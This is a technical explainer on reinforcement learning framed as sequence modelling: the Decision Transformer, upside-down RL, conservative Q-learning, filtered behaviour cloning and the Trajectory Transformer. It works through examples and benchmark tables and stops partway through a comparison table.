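# Decision Transformer and algorithm distillation: reinforcement learning as sequence modelling

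## Reinforcement learning, transformers and learning from context

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards, usually by trial and error. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is trained to predict the next item in a sequence. Researchers can combine the two by writing an agent's experience as a sequence and training a transformer to continue it. The Decision Transformer, published in 2021, is trained on recorded attempts at a task, while algorithm distillation, published in 2022, uses records of whole training runs.

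### States, actions and rewards

In one example task, an agent searches a 9×9 grid for a goal cell without being able to see which cell it is. The agent starts in the centre and moves up, down, left or right at each step. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. Its position is the state and its move is the action. An episode is one attempt, which here ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 steps. A trajectory is the record of an episode's states, actions and rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may give a single action or a probability for each.

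If the goal never moves, the agent's position and next move determine what can happen next, regardless of how the agent got there. A problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for rewards.

Now suppose that each task has its own goal cell, which stays fixed for all the episodes of that task. The full state consists of the agent's position and the goal's location, but the agent observes only its position, so the task is partially observable. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats families of tasks that differ in a fixed hidden quantity as a special kind of partially observable Markov decision process.

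An ideal agent would use its memory here to keep a belief state, meaning a probability for every possible value of what it cannot see, and update it by Bayes' rule. At the start, each of the 80 cells other than the centre has probability 1/80. After the agent has visited 20 of them without reward, each of the remaining 60 has probability 1/60. Once it finds the goal, that cell has probability 1, and in the next episode the agent can walk straight there in at most eight moves. This calculation is easy on a small grid, though Murphy calls the exact version "wildly intractable" in general. The agent improves a great deal between its first episode and its last because its history grows, while its rule for turning a history into an action stays the same.

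### Returns, values and temporal-difference learning

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The return-to-go is the sum from the present step to the end. If an episode has three steps with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the return is 3, and the returns-to-go are:

| Step | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each entry equals the present reward plus the entry below it, so a program fills in the column from the bottom after the episode is over. Many methods also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours reaching the reward sooner. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) omits the discount, as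 does the table.

A value function gives the expected return-to-go under a given policy. The state value V(s) is the return expected from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the return expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

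The standard way to estimate these values is temporal-difference learning, which moves an estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In symbols, after a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the update is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose that on the grid with a fixed goal, the current estimates are 0.5 for one cell and 0.8 for its neighbour, which is closer to the goal. The agent steps from the first cell to the second and receives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.22 above the old estimate. With α = 0.5, the estimate rises by half of that difference, from 0.5 to 0.61.

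The agent does not have to wait for the end of the episode to correct an estimate, because it can use another estimate to do so. This is called bootstrapping. With enough repetitions, the effect of the reward spreads back from the goal, cell by cell. Q-learning applies the same idea to action values, using the highest estimated value among the next state's actions as its target. Taking that maximum causes most of the problems in offline reinforcement learning, the setting in which the Decision Transformer was introduced.

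### Why a fixed dataset is hard to learn from

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction during training. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset is the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where hospitals hold records of past treatments but letting a partly trained program experiment on patients would be unacceptable.

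If the recorded data contain no examples of high-reward states, the algorithm may have no way to discover them. Levine and colleagues think a subtler difficulty matters more in practice. A policy can only beat the recorded behaviour by acting differently, so the algorithm has to estimate the results of actions that the data rarely or never include.

Those estimates are too low as often as they are too high, but they do damage because maximising selects the high ones. Suppose all four actions in a state are truly worth 0.5. The dataset contains hundreds of examples of three of them, and their estimates are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. It contains only two examples of the fourth, whose estimate could as easily be 0.2 as 0.8. If it is 0.2, the maximum over the four is 0.51, so the error does no harm. If it is 0.8, it becomes the maximum, and bootstrapping passes the excess on to every state that leads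 to this one.

An agent that can still act will try a move it overrates, get a disappointing result and lower its estimate. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't make this correction, so the errors build up as training goes on. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a standard algorithm learned from fixed records of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The return first rose and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes using actions with less uncertain values in the temporal-difference update.

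The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of whatever the data support poorly. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, CQL. CQL keeps the ordinary temporal-difference loss and adds a penalty equal to the average estimated value of the actions the learned policy favours, minus that of the actions in the dataset. Training to shrink this penalty lowers the estimates for the favoured actions and raises them for the recorded ones. These effects cancel for an action the policy chooses exactly as often as it appears in the data, but the estimate drops for an action the policy chooses far more often.

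Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the learned values averaged over the actions the policy chooses do not, with high probability, exceed the policy's true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small demonstration using a simulated retailer. The retailer has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock, and chooses one of ten prices each period while demand shifts. Each algorithm learned from 500 recorded episodes. Fitted Q-iteration, which is roughly Q-learning run repeatedly on the same records with no pessimism, earned 24.7% of the best achievable return, while CQL earned 92.6%. The size of the gap deserves some caution, because Rawat gave CQL a common stabilising device but deliberately left it out of fitted Q-iteration to make the failure visible.

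Pessimism also cannot make up for missing data. In another of Rawat's examples, the problem is when to replace an engine. The right decision is to replace it at high mileage, but the log contains no case of this. The true value of replacing it is 4.31, against 4.08 for keeping it. CQL estimated −2.78 for replacing and 2.00 for keeping, so it would keep the worn engine. Fitted Q-iteration made the same choice.

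### Copying the recorded actions

Behaviour cloning is a much simpler approach that ignores reward. It uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the action taken in each recorded state. Because it doesn't estimate values, it can't overestimate them. In Rawat's pricing problem, it earned 96.8% of the best achievable return and beat CQL, because the recorded pricing policy was already close to optimal.

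Behaviour cloning does poorly when the recorded episodes mix good and bad behaviour. If the agent sets off to the left, away from the goal, in 70% of the recorded episodes on the grid and towards the goal in the other 30%, a faithful clone will go left 70% of the time. The recorded rewards make no difference because training never uses them.

Training on good records carries risks too. Levine and colleagues discuss a case in which every recorded state is labelled with the optimal action. Let ε be the cloned policy's error rate on states like those in the data, and H the number of steps in an episode. The best general bound on the number of mistakes per episode then grows with H²ε. If the trainer can also collect labels for the states that the learned policy itself reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For 50 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 2.5 and 0.05 mistakes,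 ignoring constant factors. The first bound is larger because one mistake can take the agent to a state unlike any in the dataset, where its error rate may be far higher, and it may not recover before the episode ends. A transformer that learns by predicting recorded actions faces the same risk.

### Tokens, attention and context length

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, a token can stand for a state, an action or a number such as a reward. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates the vectors layer by layer.

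Self-attention is the step that lets tokens affect one another. For each token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector (which is different from the value of a state). It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens that token can attend to, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the output comes from the higher-scoring token's value vector.

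With causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The network can therefore make a prediction at every position of a recorded sequence in a single pass, each without access to the correct answer.

The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action, and they compute the loss on the actions alone. A transformer trained with such a loss that reads only past states and actions is doing behaviour cloning with a memory of earlier steps. To get more than that, the designer has to put other information into the sequences or choose which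 sequences to train on.

The context is the part of the sequence that the model can read at once, and the context length is its maximum size. Chen and colleagues use three tokens for each time step and, for most of the Atari video games they test, give the model the last 30 steps, or 90 tokens. Anything older has no effect on the next action. On the grid, where episodes last 20 steps, a 30-step context would hold one and a half episodes, so a goal that the agent found three episodes ago would no longer be in the model's input.

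### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

In-weights learning changes a network's parameters, also called its weights. All the training described so far is of this kind. In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through its input, while the parameters stay fixed. For example, a language model has learned in context if it reads three invented words with their meanings and then uses the words correctly. It loses this ability when the definitions are removed from the input.

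On the grid, whether the model needs to learn from context depends on the training data. If the goal is always in the top right corner, training can store "go up and right" in the weights, and the model can ignore its history. If the goal's location varies between tasks, no fixed direction works for all of them, and the only evidence of where the goal is comes from the context.

Experiments with transformers on labelled examples support the same conclusion. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that in-context learning emerged more readily when related items appeared in bursts, when the data had many rare classes, and when the same item could carry different labels at different times. In most cases the models favoured either learning from context or learning stored in their weights, at the expense of the other. In-context learning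 can also fade with further training. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), Chan, Chen and colleagues explain its rise and decline with a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor that relies on the weights and one that relies on the context. They found matching behaviour in a full transformer. A transformer architecture and a long context therefore do not by themselves ensure that a model learns from its context.

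In-context reinforcement learning is the narrower case in which a model improves by trial and error across its context, with its parameters fixed. If a model reads a record of an expert walking to the goal and then walks there too, it has learned in context, but the expert did the searching. To count as in-context reinforcement learning, the model has to search for the goal itself and use its own failures to do better in later episodes.

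The Decision Transformer and algorithm distillation use sequence prediction for different purposes. The Decision Transformer aims to produce a good policy from recorded data. Its natural comparisons are CQL and behaviour cloning, and the test is the return it earns on the task the data came from. Algorithm distillation aims to produce a procedure that learns, so the test is whether returns rise from one episode to the next on a task absent from training, while the weights stay fixed. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, a model that always walks straight to the top right corner has a perfect policy for a goal in that corner, but if the goal moves, it will still walk to the same corner in every episode.

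## 2019–2021: from asking for a return to the Decision Transformer

Behaviour cloning copies bad episodes as faithfully as good ones because it never uses the recorded rewards. In 2019, researchers proposed giving the network the return that followed each recorded action as an extra input. The network then learns which actions tend to come before high returns and which before low ones, and a user can set this input to a high return when the network acts. This general approach is called return-conditioned supervised learning.

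Suppose that, on the grid with a fixed goal, only episodes that began with a move towards the goal reached it. A return-conditioned network given a target return of 1 then moves the agent towards the goal, even if most recorded episodes began in the wrong direction.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) is named for how its method swaps the usual roles of rewards and actions. An action-value function takes an action as input and predicts the return, whereas this network takes a desired return as input and outputs an action. It also takes a time limit, so a full command specifies how much reward to obtain and within how many steps.

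Any stretch of recorded experience is an example of how to carry out some command, even if nobody gave that command at the time. If an agent collected 7 points in 12 steps, its first action is a training example for the command "collect 7 points in 12 steps" from that starting state. Each choice of start and end gives another example, so a record of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a working algorithm. When there are few states and actions, simple counting is enough:

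P(a | s, R, H) = N(a, s, R, H) / N(s, R, H)

N(s, R, H) is the number of recorded segments that start in state s, run for H steps and have a total reward of R. N(a, s, R, H) is the number of those whose first action was a. In their four-state example, one action in the starting state ends the episode immediately with a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the only action gives a reward of −1. If the command is a return of 1 in one step, an agent using these counts chooses the first action. If the command is the same return in two steps, it chooses the other, because 2 − 1 = 1.

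Counting fails when the data contain no segment that matches the command exactly, so Srivastava and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the same probabilities. (The network is a matter of choice: *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) also allows a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees.)

This agent gathers its own data instead of learning from a fixed dataset. It starts with random episodes and keeps only the best ones. After each round of training, it sets a target return between the average of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that. If those episodes average 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, the next targets fall between 100 and 110. Some attempts succeed, partly by chance, and the agent adds the new episodes to its training data.

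Srivastava and colleagues compared the method with established algorithms on four simulated tasks, running each algorithm 20 times. On a spacecraft-landing task, the method did about as well as DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep network, but learned more slowly than another standard method. It clearly did best on a task from the video game Doom. It was much slower to learn to balance a double pendulum, and in a few runs it never learned to.

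They also tested whether a trained agent achieves the return it is commanded to, or simply the highest return it can. For one spacecraft agent, they tried a range of desired returns and found a correlation of about 0.98 with the average returns achieved, although some other agents did not produce very low returns when commanded to. Performance depended on the network's design. When they simply appended the command to the state, results varied widely between runs. They had more success with layers in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes the network's output depend more strongly on the command.

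Schmidhuber also proposed commanding an agent to obtain more than a given return, rather than an exact return. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) later trained agents to follow such commands in two small problems.

### Why poor trajectories are useful examples

Kumar, Peng and Levine reached the same idea at about the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They argued that a trajectory with a return of 20 is a bad demonstration of how to get 100 but a correct demonstration of how to get 20. The learner can therefore use all the data and doesn't need an expert.

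They also derived the method from a standard goal, which is to raise the average return without moving too far from the recorded behaviour. Let p(τ, Z) be the probability that the behaviour policy produces trajectory τ with return Z. The best distribution under this constraint multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(Z/β), where β controls how far it may move. It splits into two parts:

- p\*(τ | Z) = p(τ | Z)
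- p\*(Z) ∝ p(Z) exp(Z/β)

In the first line, the way to obtain a given return is the same as in the data, so supervised learning can copy it. In the second, all the improvement comes from asking for high returns more often. For example, if returns of 0 and 10 are equally common and β is 5, the new distribution gives 10 a probability of about 88%. The derivation assumes the agent can select whole trajectories, which isn't true when chance affects the outcome.

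Kumar, Peng and Levine tried two versions, one conditioned on the return and the other on the advantage, which is the return minus the estimated value of the state. The advantage version did substantially better on all their tasks, but it requires a learned value function.

They also ran both versions offline, on a million steps from a single partly trained policy. The advantage version beat the policy that produced the data, while the simpler return version did only about as well as behaviour cloning. One likely reason is that a single policy's episodes differ little in skill, so their returns give little information about which actions were good.

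### How the Decision Transformer works

Chen and colleagues kept the simpler version, which conditions on the return, but replaced the small network with a transformer that reads many past steps. They describe context length and architecture as the main practical differences from the earlier methods.

To prepare the data, a program writes each recorded episode as a sequence of return-to-go, state and action, repeated for each step, and leaves out the rewards themselves. The earlier example of an episode with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 becomes:

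3, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 2, s₃, a₃

The model reads the last K steps, which make 3K tokens. For the simulated robots K is usually 20, giving 60 tokens. A separate linear layer for each type of token turns the returns, states and actions into vectors of the same length, here 128 numbers. If the state is an image, a convolutional network converts it instead. The model also learns a vector for each time step of the episode and adds it to all three of that step's tokens, whereas a language model gives each token its own position.

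The transformer predicts each action from its output at the preceding state token. Causal attention gives that token access to the current return-to-go, the current state and everything earlier in the context. The model is trained only to predict actions, as Chen and colleagues found no improvement from also predicting states or returns.

Once training is over, the user supplies a target return and the model acts in a loop:

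1. The program gives the model the target return and the starting state.
2. The model outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target and adds the result, the new state and the action to the context.
4. The loop repeats until the episode ends, keeping only the last K steps.

Suppose the user asks for 3 in the example above. If the first reward is 0 and the second is 1, the successive requests are 3, 3 and 2, which match the training sequence. If the second reward is 0 instead, the third request stays at 3. When the last step can bring at most 2, no recorded sequence looks like this, and the model has to generalise. Srivastava and colleagues had met a similar problem in the spacecraft task, where negative rewards raise the remaining request. They capped the request at an estimate of the highest possible return.

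The model does not estimate values and needs no pessimism. Chen and colleagues suggest that pessimism is unnecessary because the model, unlike Q-learning, never searches for the action that maximises a learned function.

The user still has to choose the target return. For most of the robots, Chen and colleagues based it on an expert's return, but for HalfCheetah, the running robot, they found that half the expert's return worked better. In the Atari games, they asked for either the highest return in the dataset or about five times that amount. A user who can't test the policy before deploying it would have to guess which target to use.

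### Finding short paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a graph of 20 nodes. The agent moves along edges and receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a goal node, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no expert examples.

In this experiment the model generates its own target. Chen and colleagues train it to predict return tokens as well as actions, so at each node it gives a probability for every possible path length. They multiply this probability by the tenth power of a prior that favours short paths. The prior for length k is proportional to T + 1 − k, where T is 10.

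Length 2 gets 9 and length 5 gets 6, so the prior favours length 2 by a factor of (9/6)¹⁰, or about 58. The model's own probabilities keep the choice realistic. If no edge leads straight to the goal, the model should give length 1 a probability near zero, and the prior favours length 1 over length 2 by a factor of only about 2.9, far too little to make up for that.

The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. Many repeated a segment of a recorded walk, but 15.8% matched no recorded trajectory. In these, the model had joined parts of different walks. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call this stitching. If one trajectory goes from A to B and another from B to C, an agent can combine them to travel from A to C.

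For example, suppose one recorded walk steps from A to B and then takes four more steps to the goal, while another reaches B from elsewhere and gets to the goal in one more step. From A, the model may predict five steps and move to B. At B it predicts a length again, and the prior makes it more likely to predict one step. The usual acting loop would subtract the reward and set the target to four steps. Even with the prior, the model has to generalise, because in the recorded walks a return of −5 is always followed by −4. Chen and colleagues didn't use this prior in their other experiments, so the graph result is weak evidence that the standard Decision Transformer can stitch.

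### Atari games

For the Atari experiments, Chen and colleagues used the DQN-replay dataset, a log of a DQN agent's experience as it learned to play. They used 1% of it, or 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded for each game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
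| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The Decision Transformer beat CQL, the pessimistic form of Q-learning, in Breakout and Seaquest and came close in Pong, but it did far worse in Qbert. Its lead in Breakout is uncertain because its score is an average of only three training runs, with a standard deviation of 97.5, which is larger than the lead. In Seaquest, all the methods scored less than 3% of the way from random play to the professional.

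The behaviour-cloning column comes from the same transformer without the return tokens, so comparing it with the Decision Transformer shows what the return adds. The return nearly doubled the score in Breakout and raised it by about 21 points in Pong, but made no clear difference in Qbert.

The last column gives the scores when the model could read only the current step. In Pong, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5, although reinforcement-learning researchers usually expect one step to be enough in these games because each state already includes several recent frames. The model without a history scored lower than the one without a target return in all four games, but in Qbert the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

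Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the history helps the model work out which policy produced the actions it is reading. The log contains play from every stage of the DQN agent's training, so the right prediction depends on which stage the episode came from. They didn't test this hypothesis. If it is correct, the Decision Transformer learns from its context what kind of policy it is reading, but doesn't use that context to improve by trial and error.

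### The simulated robots of D4RL

D4RL is a collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues built for comparing offline methods. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, with several datasets for each. Chen and colleagues used these:

- **Medium** contains a million steps from one policy whose training stopped early. It scores about a third as well as an expert.
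- **Medium-replay** contains everything that an agent experienced on the way to that level.
- **Medium-expert** combines a million steps from the medium policy with a million from an expert.

Returns differ widely between robots, so Fu and colleagues define a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135. Chen and colleagues' target of 6,000 therefore corresponds to a score of 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 51.

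The table below gives two sets of results for CQL. Chen and colleagues copied theirs from the original CQL paper, while *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) uses results from a later paper.

| Dataset | Robot | Decision Transformer | CQL (Chen and colleagues) | CQL (Janner and colleagues) | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
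| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 86.8 | 62.4 | 91.6 | 59.9 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 107.6 | 111.0 | 105.4 | 79.6 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 108.1 | 98.7 | 108.8 | 36.6 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| Medium | Hopper | 67.6 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 63.9 |
| Medium | Walker | 74.0 | 79.2 | 72.5 | 77.3 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 4.3 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 82.7 | 48.6 | 95.0 | 27.6 |
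| Medium-replay | Walker | 66.6 | 26.7 | 77.2 | 36.9 |
| **Average** | | **74.7** | **63.9** | **77.6** | **47.7** |

On Chen and colleagues' figures, the Decision Transformer beats CQL by 74.7 to 63.9. (A lower average for CQL, 54.2, also circulates. It includes three datasets for Reacher, a simulated arm that isn't part of D4RL, and the matching figure for the Decision Transformer is 69.2.)

Decision Transformer's whole lead over CQL comes from three of the nine rows: HalfCheetah on medium-expert data, and Hopper and Walker on medium-replay data. Over the other six, the two methods are almost level. In the later set of results, CQL is ahead in all three of those rows and has the higher average, so Decision Transformer's original lead is not secure. The change might come from a different version of the datasets, a better implementation of CQL, or both.

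The gain over behaviour cloning is much larger, but it depends on the data. On the medium datasets, which come from a single policy, both methods average 61.4. The Decision Transformer averages 100.8 on medium-expert data, against 58.7 for behaviour cloning, and 62.0 on medium-replay data, against 22.9. Conditioning on the return helps when the dataset mixes good and bad behaviour and does little when one policy produced all of it, which fits what Kumar, Peng and Levine found offline in 2019. The comparison is less clean than the one on Atari, because behaviour cloning here used a simpler network with no history.

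Chen and colleagues also varied the target return and recorded the return the model achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task they tried, and nearly equal on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, a high enough target produced a return above any in the dataset. The paper lists a single target of 6,000 for HalfCheetah, but the model's score of 86.8 on medium-expert data corresponds to a return of about 10,500. Either the model far exceeded its target, or Chen and colleagues used a higher one for that dataset.

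Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their D4RL benchmark does not test random environments in depth, although chance plays a large part in areas such as medicine and finance.

### Comparison with filtered behaviour cloning

If a high target makes the model imitate the best trajectories, the simpler method of discarding the poor trajectories and cloning the rest might work just as well. To test this, Chen and colleagues ranked the trajectories in each dataset by episode return, kept the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the time steps, and ran ordinary behaviour cloning on those. They call this method percentile behaviour cloning (%BC), and a more general name for it is filtered behaviour cloning.

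The Decision Transformer paper reports the full comparison for the medium and medium-replay datasets, including Reacher. Keeping only the top 10% of the data gave an average score of 56.7. The June 2021 version lists the Decision Transformer's average as 56.1, but the eight scores above it in the table average 54.9. Filtering did slightly better by either figure.

Chen and colleagues argue that filtered behaviour cloning isn't a realistic method, because finding the best percentage requires trial runs in the environment. The objection has some force, but the same 10% gave this average across all eight datasets, so the result didn't depend on tuning the percentage for each dataset. The Decision Transformer also has a setting to choose, the target return.

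On the Atari games, by contrast, cloning the top 10% of the data did much worse than the Decision Transformer, scoring 28.5 against 267.5 in Breakout and 2.5 against 106.1 in Pong. The filter leaves only 50,000 of the 500,000 steps, which seems to be too few to learn from images. Cloning the full dataset did much better than cloning the best tenth of it. The Decision Transformer's clearest advantage over filtering is that it can learn from all the episodes and still aim to match the best ones, though this advantage disappears when there is plenty of data.

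### Rewards that arrive late

In the Key-to-Door task, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and then enters a room with a door. It receives a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The data come from agents that moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time.

| Method | Success with 1,000 trajectories | Success with 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
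| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Temporal-difference learning has to pass the value of the key back through every step between the door and the first room. The Decision Transformer doesn't, because the return-to-go in a successful trajectory is 1 from the first step, so the action of picking up the key is paired with a 1 in the training data. Filtered behaviour cloning, which here used only the successful trajectories, gets the same benefit. The result therefore supports using the final outcome as a label, but doesn't show that a transformer is needed.

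Chen and colleagues also changed the Hopper datasets so that all the reward arrives at the last step of the episode.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer, usual rewards | Decision Transformer, delayed | CQL, usual rewards | CQL, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 |

The delay hardly affects the Decision Transformer, because it only changes each return-to-go to the return for the whole episode. The delay makes the problem harder for CQL, because the final reward depends on everything the robot did earlier, which its present state doesn't record. Srivastava and colleagues had made the same change to their tasks in 2019. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance, while the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed.

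### The Trajectory Transformer: planning instead of asking

Janner and colleagues' Trajectory Transformer appeared at the same time as the Decision Transformer and also treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. It predicts the whole trajectory, including the states and rewards, and uses these predictions to compare possible plans.

The model handles numbers much as a language model handles words. It splits the range of each state and action dimension into 100 bins and uses the bin a value falls into as its token. For a robot with 11 numbers in its state and 3 in its action, one step takes 16 tokens: 14 for the state and action, one for the reward and one for the discounted return-to-go. The Decision Transformer would use three tokens for the same step. Training maximises the probability of each token given the earlier ones, so the same network learns how the robot moves, how the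 behaviour policy acts and what rewards follow.

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal shares of the data. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, where the robot's velocities cover a wide range, equal-width bins were too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements. The score was 40.8 with equal widths and 95.0 with equal shares.

To choose an action, the planner uses beam search, a method that language models use to find likely sentences. Beam search usually builds many sequences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each stage. In Janner and colleagues' version, the model generates likely continuations of each plan, and the planner keeps the plans with the highest total of predicted rewards so far plus predicted return-to-go.

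For example, a plan with predicted rewards of 1 and 1 and a predicted return-to-go of 5 after that totals 7, while a plan with rewards of 3 and 0 and a return-to-go of 1 totals 4. The planner ranks the first plan higher even though its predicted rewards so far are lower. In the standard set-up, the planner keeps up to 256 plans and looks 15 steps ahead. The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan, then the search starts again from the new state.

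The Decision Transformer outputs the action that its training data associate with the requested return. It never predicts what that action will lead to, and nothing in the method corrects an unrealistic request. The Trajectory Transformer needs no target return because it compares the predicted results of many candidate actions and takes the best.

As in Q-learning, searching for the plan with the best predicted rewards may select plans whose rewards the model overestimates. Janner and colleagues limit this by considering only actions to which the model assigns high probability, which keeps the plans close to the recorded behaviour. The predicted return-to-go estimates how well the behaviour policy would do from that point, rather than the better policy that the planner follows, so they use it only as a rough guide for the search.

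On the nine locomotion datasets, the Trajectory Transformer with equal-share bins averaged 78.9, compared with 77.6 for the later CQL results and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. With equal-width bins it averaged 72.6. The differences are small. With a long context, the Trajectory Transformer could take several seconds to plan a single action, which is too slow to control most real machines.

To test how much the model's predictions depend on its history, Janner and colleagues also trained it on a simulated humanoid and compared it with a version that could see only one step back. The two were about equally accurate when the full state was visible, but history helped more when half of the state's numbers were hidden at random. The contrast with Pong, where the Decision Transformer's performance collapsed without its history, fits Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, because a single policy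 produced the humanoid data and the model did not have to work out which policy was acting. The tasks and models differ in too many other ways for the contrast to confirm the hypothesis.

AntMaze, another part of D4RL, exposed a weakness that the locomotion tasks had not. A four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and is rewarded only when it reaches the goal. In most of the datasets, the recorded robot walked between other pairs of places, so a successful agent has to stitch together parts of different trajectories.

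| Maze and dataset | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | Implicit Q-learning | Trajectory Transformer with Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 54.6 | 59.2 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 93.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 | 66.7 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 | 60.0 |

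The Decision Transformer never reached the goal in the four larger settings. If few or none of the recorded trajectories lead from the start to the goal, the model has almost no examples of a return of 1 to imitate. The Trajectory Transformer could not rely on its own return-to-go predictions either, because nearly all the recorded trajectories have a return of zero. For these mazes, Janner and colleagues replaced the predictions with action values from implicit Q-learning, another offline method. The planner then did better than implicit Q-learning alone, but it needed values from temporal-difference learning to do so.

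## 2021–2022: what conditioning on the return computes, and when it fails

The Decision Transformer extends ordinary behaviour cloning with a target return and a transformer that reads the recent history. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) kept the target but dropped the transformer, to see how much the target achieves without it. In 2022, other researchers worked out which policy this kind of training produces when data are unlimited. They found that the training can fail when luck affects the return, when high returns are very rare in the data, or when the best route combines parts of different trajectories.

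### A small network instead of a transformer

Emmons and colleagues trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and no memory of earlier steps. Its input is the current state plus one fact about what happened later in the trajectory. In the return version, this is the average reward over the remaining steps. In the goal version, it is a state the agent reached later, so the recorded action becomes an example of how to reach it.

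The table gives average scores on D4RL tasks. The nine locomotion datasets are the ones Chen and colleagues used for the Decision Transformer. In Kitchen, a robot arm must complete several jobs, such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch.

| Tasks | Small network, return | Small network, goal | Decision Transformer | CQL | Filtered behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
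| Locomotion, nine datasets | 71.7 | – | 74.7 | 80.6 | 74.0 | 51.9 |
| Locomotion, random data | 3.8 | – | 3.9 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
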